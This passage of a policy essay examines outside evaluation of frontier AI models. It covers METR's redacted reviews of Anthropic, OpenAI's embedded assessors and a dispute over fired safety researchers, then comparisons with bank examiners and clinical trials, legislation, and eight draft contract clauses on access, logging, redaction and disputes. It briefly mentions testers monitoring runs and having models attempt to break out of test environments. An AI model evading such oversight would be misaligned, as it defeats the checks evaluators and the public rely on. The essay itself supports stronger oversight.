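| METR's report on four companies, early 2026 | Approve the disclosure of non-public information | METR published a joint public report |
| METR's review of 20 October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
| METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |
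| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | Redact confidential information and request delays | Not yet clear |

Anthropic had a veto over the October review but removed nothing. It removed a great deal from the November assessment, for which METR disclosed only a right to redact. This is likely because the October review relied only on the company's internal risk report, while the November assessment drew on months of secret data. Evaluators with deeper access see more that a developer may want to hide, so when they negotiate for better access they also need to negotiate better publication terms.

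In November, METR gained the useful right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same terms, described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers of these two reports know far more about what is missing than readers of most government reports do.

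### OpenAI's assessors and the dismissed researchers

OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, the last two of which specialise in studying how AI models work. Each organisation has agreed a scope with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

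An agreed scope helps both sides prepare, but it could stop an assessor from following up a problem it notices outside that scope. OpenAI's right to request a delay is harmless if the assessor can refuse. Otherwise, the length of the delay matters a great deal, and the announced terms do not appear to set a maximum.

A month earlier, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned METR. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

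The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with them. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher whose job is to talk to an evaluator could still break a rule about what to share or how. Whichever side is right, the dispute matters for outside testing because evaluators learn a lot from a company's staff, and employees who don't know which conversations are safe will say less. An agreement could prevent this by naming the staff who may speak to the evaluator, the subjects they may discuss and the channels they should use. The developer would also promise not to punish anyone for an honest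 answer given within those rules.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likens METR's team to resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside large banks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had made a similar comparison in September. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejected that comparison because METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away, and also doubted METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

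The objection that embedded evaluators lack the authority of bank examiners is correct. Under American federal law, examiners of national banks can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If a bank refuses to open its books to them, the government has legal grounds to take it over. If Anthropic declines an embedded evaluator's request, the evaluator can only publish that fact. Among AI regulators, the European Commission is much closer to a bank examiner, because it can order access and fine a developer that refuses.

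Bank examiners have much less freedom to publish. Their reports belong to the regulator, and a bank may not release them. The public normally sees only formal orders against a bank, which regulators issue late, if at all. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve disclosed this in its 2023 review of the collapse, although the bank's customers could have used the information earlier.

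METR can tell the public that it has a concern, which may be more useful than a bank examiner's confidential warning if the public is prepared to act. But the examiner's full findings go to an agency that can force the bank to change, while Anthropic would not show METR's full findings even to a parliamentary committee. If AI companies want their embedded evaluators to be comparable to bank examiners, they could start by letting the evaluators give unredacted reports to a public body such as UK AISI.

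Paying for embedded evaluators is another difficulty. Banks pay fees to their regulators but usually can't choose a friendlier examiner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

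### Publication clauses in clinical trials

Drug companies and hospitals have long negotiated over who may publish unwelcome results. A company often pays for a trial of its own drug, but hospital doctors run it and want to publish. The Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement, a standard contract that many American universities and drug companies use, gives the company 30 days to review a manuscript. The hospital must consider the company's comments but doesn't have to accept them. The company can have its confidential information removed and delay publication by up to 60 more days to apply for a patent.

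When a clinical trial runs at several hospitals, the joint results are normally published first. If nobody has submitted them within 12 months of the trial's end, each hospital may publish its own results. A company therefore can't block publication by never finishing the joint paper. A similar rule would help with joint government tests, where one partner might otherwise hold up the other's findings indefinitely.

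The trial contract's time limits are too long for AI. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a report delayed by 90 days could describe a model that its developer had already replaced. Two or three weeks would be a better review period for most findings.

Hospitals can insist on these clauses partly because companies need their patients. In a 2005 survey by Mello, Clarridge and Studdert in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than 85% of administrators at American medical schools said their office would reject a contract that let the company decide whether to publish. American law also requires companies to post the results of most trials of approved drugs within a year of collecting the main data. But an AI developer can launch a model without any government test, so an evaluator that insists on similar terms may lose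 its access.

### Audits in Illinois and proposals for outside checks

Legislation can give outside testers more control. SB 315, which Illinois adopted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit concerning catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the law names no body to approve them. A developer could therefore have considerable freedom to pick an auditor it likes.

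At the current pace of releases, a company would launch about six models between audits. An audit of its risk assessments need not include new tests of any model. The law will be most useful for checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures, and it won't replace testing before release. A federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments twice a year by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. California's SB 813, from September 2026, sets up a system for officially recognising evaluators but doesn't oblige any developer to use one.

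The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres check models against the NSA's secret standard. The proposal is modelled on the federal system for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product and government agencies then decide whether to authorise it. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive powerful models early, because the executive order sets no public criteria. It would base them on what each organisation does, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Publishing the criteria would not require anyone to reveal a classified test.

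Kalkar and colleagues go further and try to remove the developer's control over evaluators. They propose rules for independent verification organisations, licensed bodies of experts that would check AI systems against set criteria. Companies would pay into a common fund, and its administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing stages of the work, regardless of the result.

Before the test, the evaluator would write a plan listing the system's version, the methods and the information the evaluator needed. If the company objected to a request, it would have to propose an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets large online platforms propose alternatives when researchers ask for data. If information was still missing at the end of the test, the evaluator could report insufficient evidence, so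 a company could not pass by withholding information that might count against it.

Under this scheme, the company and an oversight body would get the full report, regulators and courts would get it where a problem needed correcting, and the public would get a statement of the result and its limits. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of these institutions don't yet exist. But a government could include the plan, the arbitrator and the finding of insufficient evidence in an ordinary contract without them. Several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI and might gain business from such a system.

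### Draft clauses

The eight clauses below would suit an agreement between a developer and a government evaluator. They should go into the binding non-disclosure agreement, because a memorandum of understanding is usually unenforceable. The developer wants the evaluator to sign the non-disclosure agreement, which gives the evaluator bargaining power.

*1. Model version. The developer will supply the version it plans to release and a helpful-only version, identify both, and keep them available for 60 days after the report.*

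OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors of its o3 model early versions and the final launch candidates. Charnock and colleagues consider it important to keep such versions available so that others can independently replicate the test. A developer will probably object that the final version is ready only days before launch. The evaluator could then do most of the work on a proxy model, and reopen the test if the final version's scores on the automated tasks differ from the proxy's by more than an agreed margin.

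The margin should allow for chance. Suppose each version makes one independent attempt at each of 100 tasks and would solve 40% of them on average. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 14 points or more would appear by chance about one time in 20. A margin of five points would cause many needless retests.

*2. Minimum time. The evaluator will have at least 20 business days of working access before release, not counting days lost to faults or safety pauses.*

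The European Code of Practice gives this period as an example. It amounts to 28 calendar days, so it would just fit within the 30 days in the American executive order. The exclusion for pauses matters because tests do get paused. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after that summer's incidents.

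Four weeks of testing before release would take up about half the usual gap between releases, and a developer may fear that a rival will launch first. If the developer refuses, the evaluator could accept ten business days before release and ten afterwards, with the same deep access throughout, and label its first report preliminary. Findings from the second half could still lead to fixes, but they would come too late to affect the launch.

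*3. Logging. The developer will not store prompts or answers from tests of a model's abilities. It may log tests of safeguards for a stated purpose and will delete those logs within 30 days. The evaluator will keep a full record and monitor every run as it happens.*

The Code of Practice already forbids signatories from storing evaluators' inputs without permission. Anthropic asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time. It also asks them to have the model try to break out of the test environment, under close supervision, before the real test starts. The clause combines the Code's rule with Anthropic's requests.

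The developer's best objection is that it may need its own records to investigate an accident. As a fallback, it could keep an encrypted log and have a third party hold the key. The third party would release the key only after an accident or a formal dispute, and the developer would delete the log if neither occurred within an agreed time.

*4. Disclosure of limits. The evaluator may always publish which version it tested, when, with what access and budget, which requests the developer declined, and what it could not assess.*

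METR's table of missing evidence is the best precedent for publishing a list of the requests a company declined. A company might object that such a list makes it look guilty when it had a good reason to refuse. The evaluator could print the company's reason beside each request, or describe the requests by type if the details are sensitive. Evaluators should give up this clause last, because it places little burden on the developer and without it readers can't tell how much the evaluator conceded on the other terms.

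*5. Review period. The developer will have ten business days to point out factual errors and request redactions. The evaluator will decide which corrections to accept, and may publish if it receives no reply.*

Ten business days is longer than the week METR gave four companies in early 2026 and shorter than the 30 days in the clinical trial contract. The last part stops a company from blocking a report by ignoring it. Developers sometimes can't repair a serious weakness in two weeks. In those cases, the evaluator could publish on time that a weakness exists but hold back the details for up to 30 business days, the usual limit in the Code of Practice.

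*6. Redaction. The developer may remove only working attacks, personal data, training methods, details of the weights and information about unreleased products. The report will mark each gap and give its category. Scores and conclusions will stay in.*

A closed list of permitted grounds for redaction lets the evaluator reject a redaction that protects only the developer's reputation. It follows the principle that a restriction should address a named risk as narrowly as possible. The developer could argue that nobody can list every secret in advance, so the agreement might let the developer propose an extra category, with reasons, for the arbitrator to approve.

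Even this list might have permitted many of Anthropic's redactions in November, because METR's evidence included internal training metrics, which could reveal something about training methods. When a redaction removes something important, the evaluator should be able to show the full report to a second body that has agreed to keep it secret. Anthropic's reply to Byrne suggests that the agreement must name that body before the test. The developer may worry about leaks, but some evaluators already have strict confidentiality rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. If the developer refuses to share the full report with anyone else, the evaluator could at least reserve the right to say which conclusions depend on hidden evidence.

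*7. Disputes. An arbitrator whom both sides choose before the test will settle disputes about access within five business days and disputes about redactions within ten.*

Kalkar and colleagues proposed using an arbitrator to settle disputes between the developer and the evaluator. The two sides should choose the arbitrator early because finding one during a 20-day test could take most of that time. A government may also need someone with security clearance. Developers are unlikely to let an outsider order them to hand over a model's weights, so the agreement could exclude the weights from the arbitrator's powers. If a developer rejects binding decisions, the arbitrator could give a written opinion instead. The developer might still ignore it, but the evaluator would be free to publish it, so the public could learn that the developer had done so.

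*8. Notice of refusal. If the developer withholds a promised model, shortens a test or withdraws, the evaluator may say so once the model is public, and may name anyone who asked for the change.*

There is little precedent for this, and METR's exercise with four companies did the opposite by letting a company leave quietly. That option makes it easier to persuade cautious companies to join, since a developer may refuse to sign an agreement that could later embarrass it. But it also prevents the public from distinguishing a company that declined a test from one that nobody asked. The last part of the clause would cover cases like the one in September 2026, when the public learned from anonymous officials that the White House wanted models kept from UK AISI. However, a developer could not promise to disclose a request that its own government had classified.

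If the developer won't accept the clause, the evaluator could publish a quarterly list of the models it tested before release. Readers could compare the list with the models that companies had launched, although a model might be missing only because the evaluator was too busy to test it. A contract can't bind a developer that refuses to sign it, but the government also hasn't promised to keep that refusal secret.
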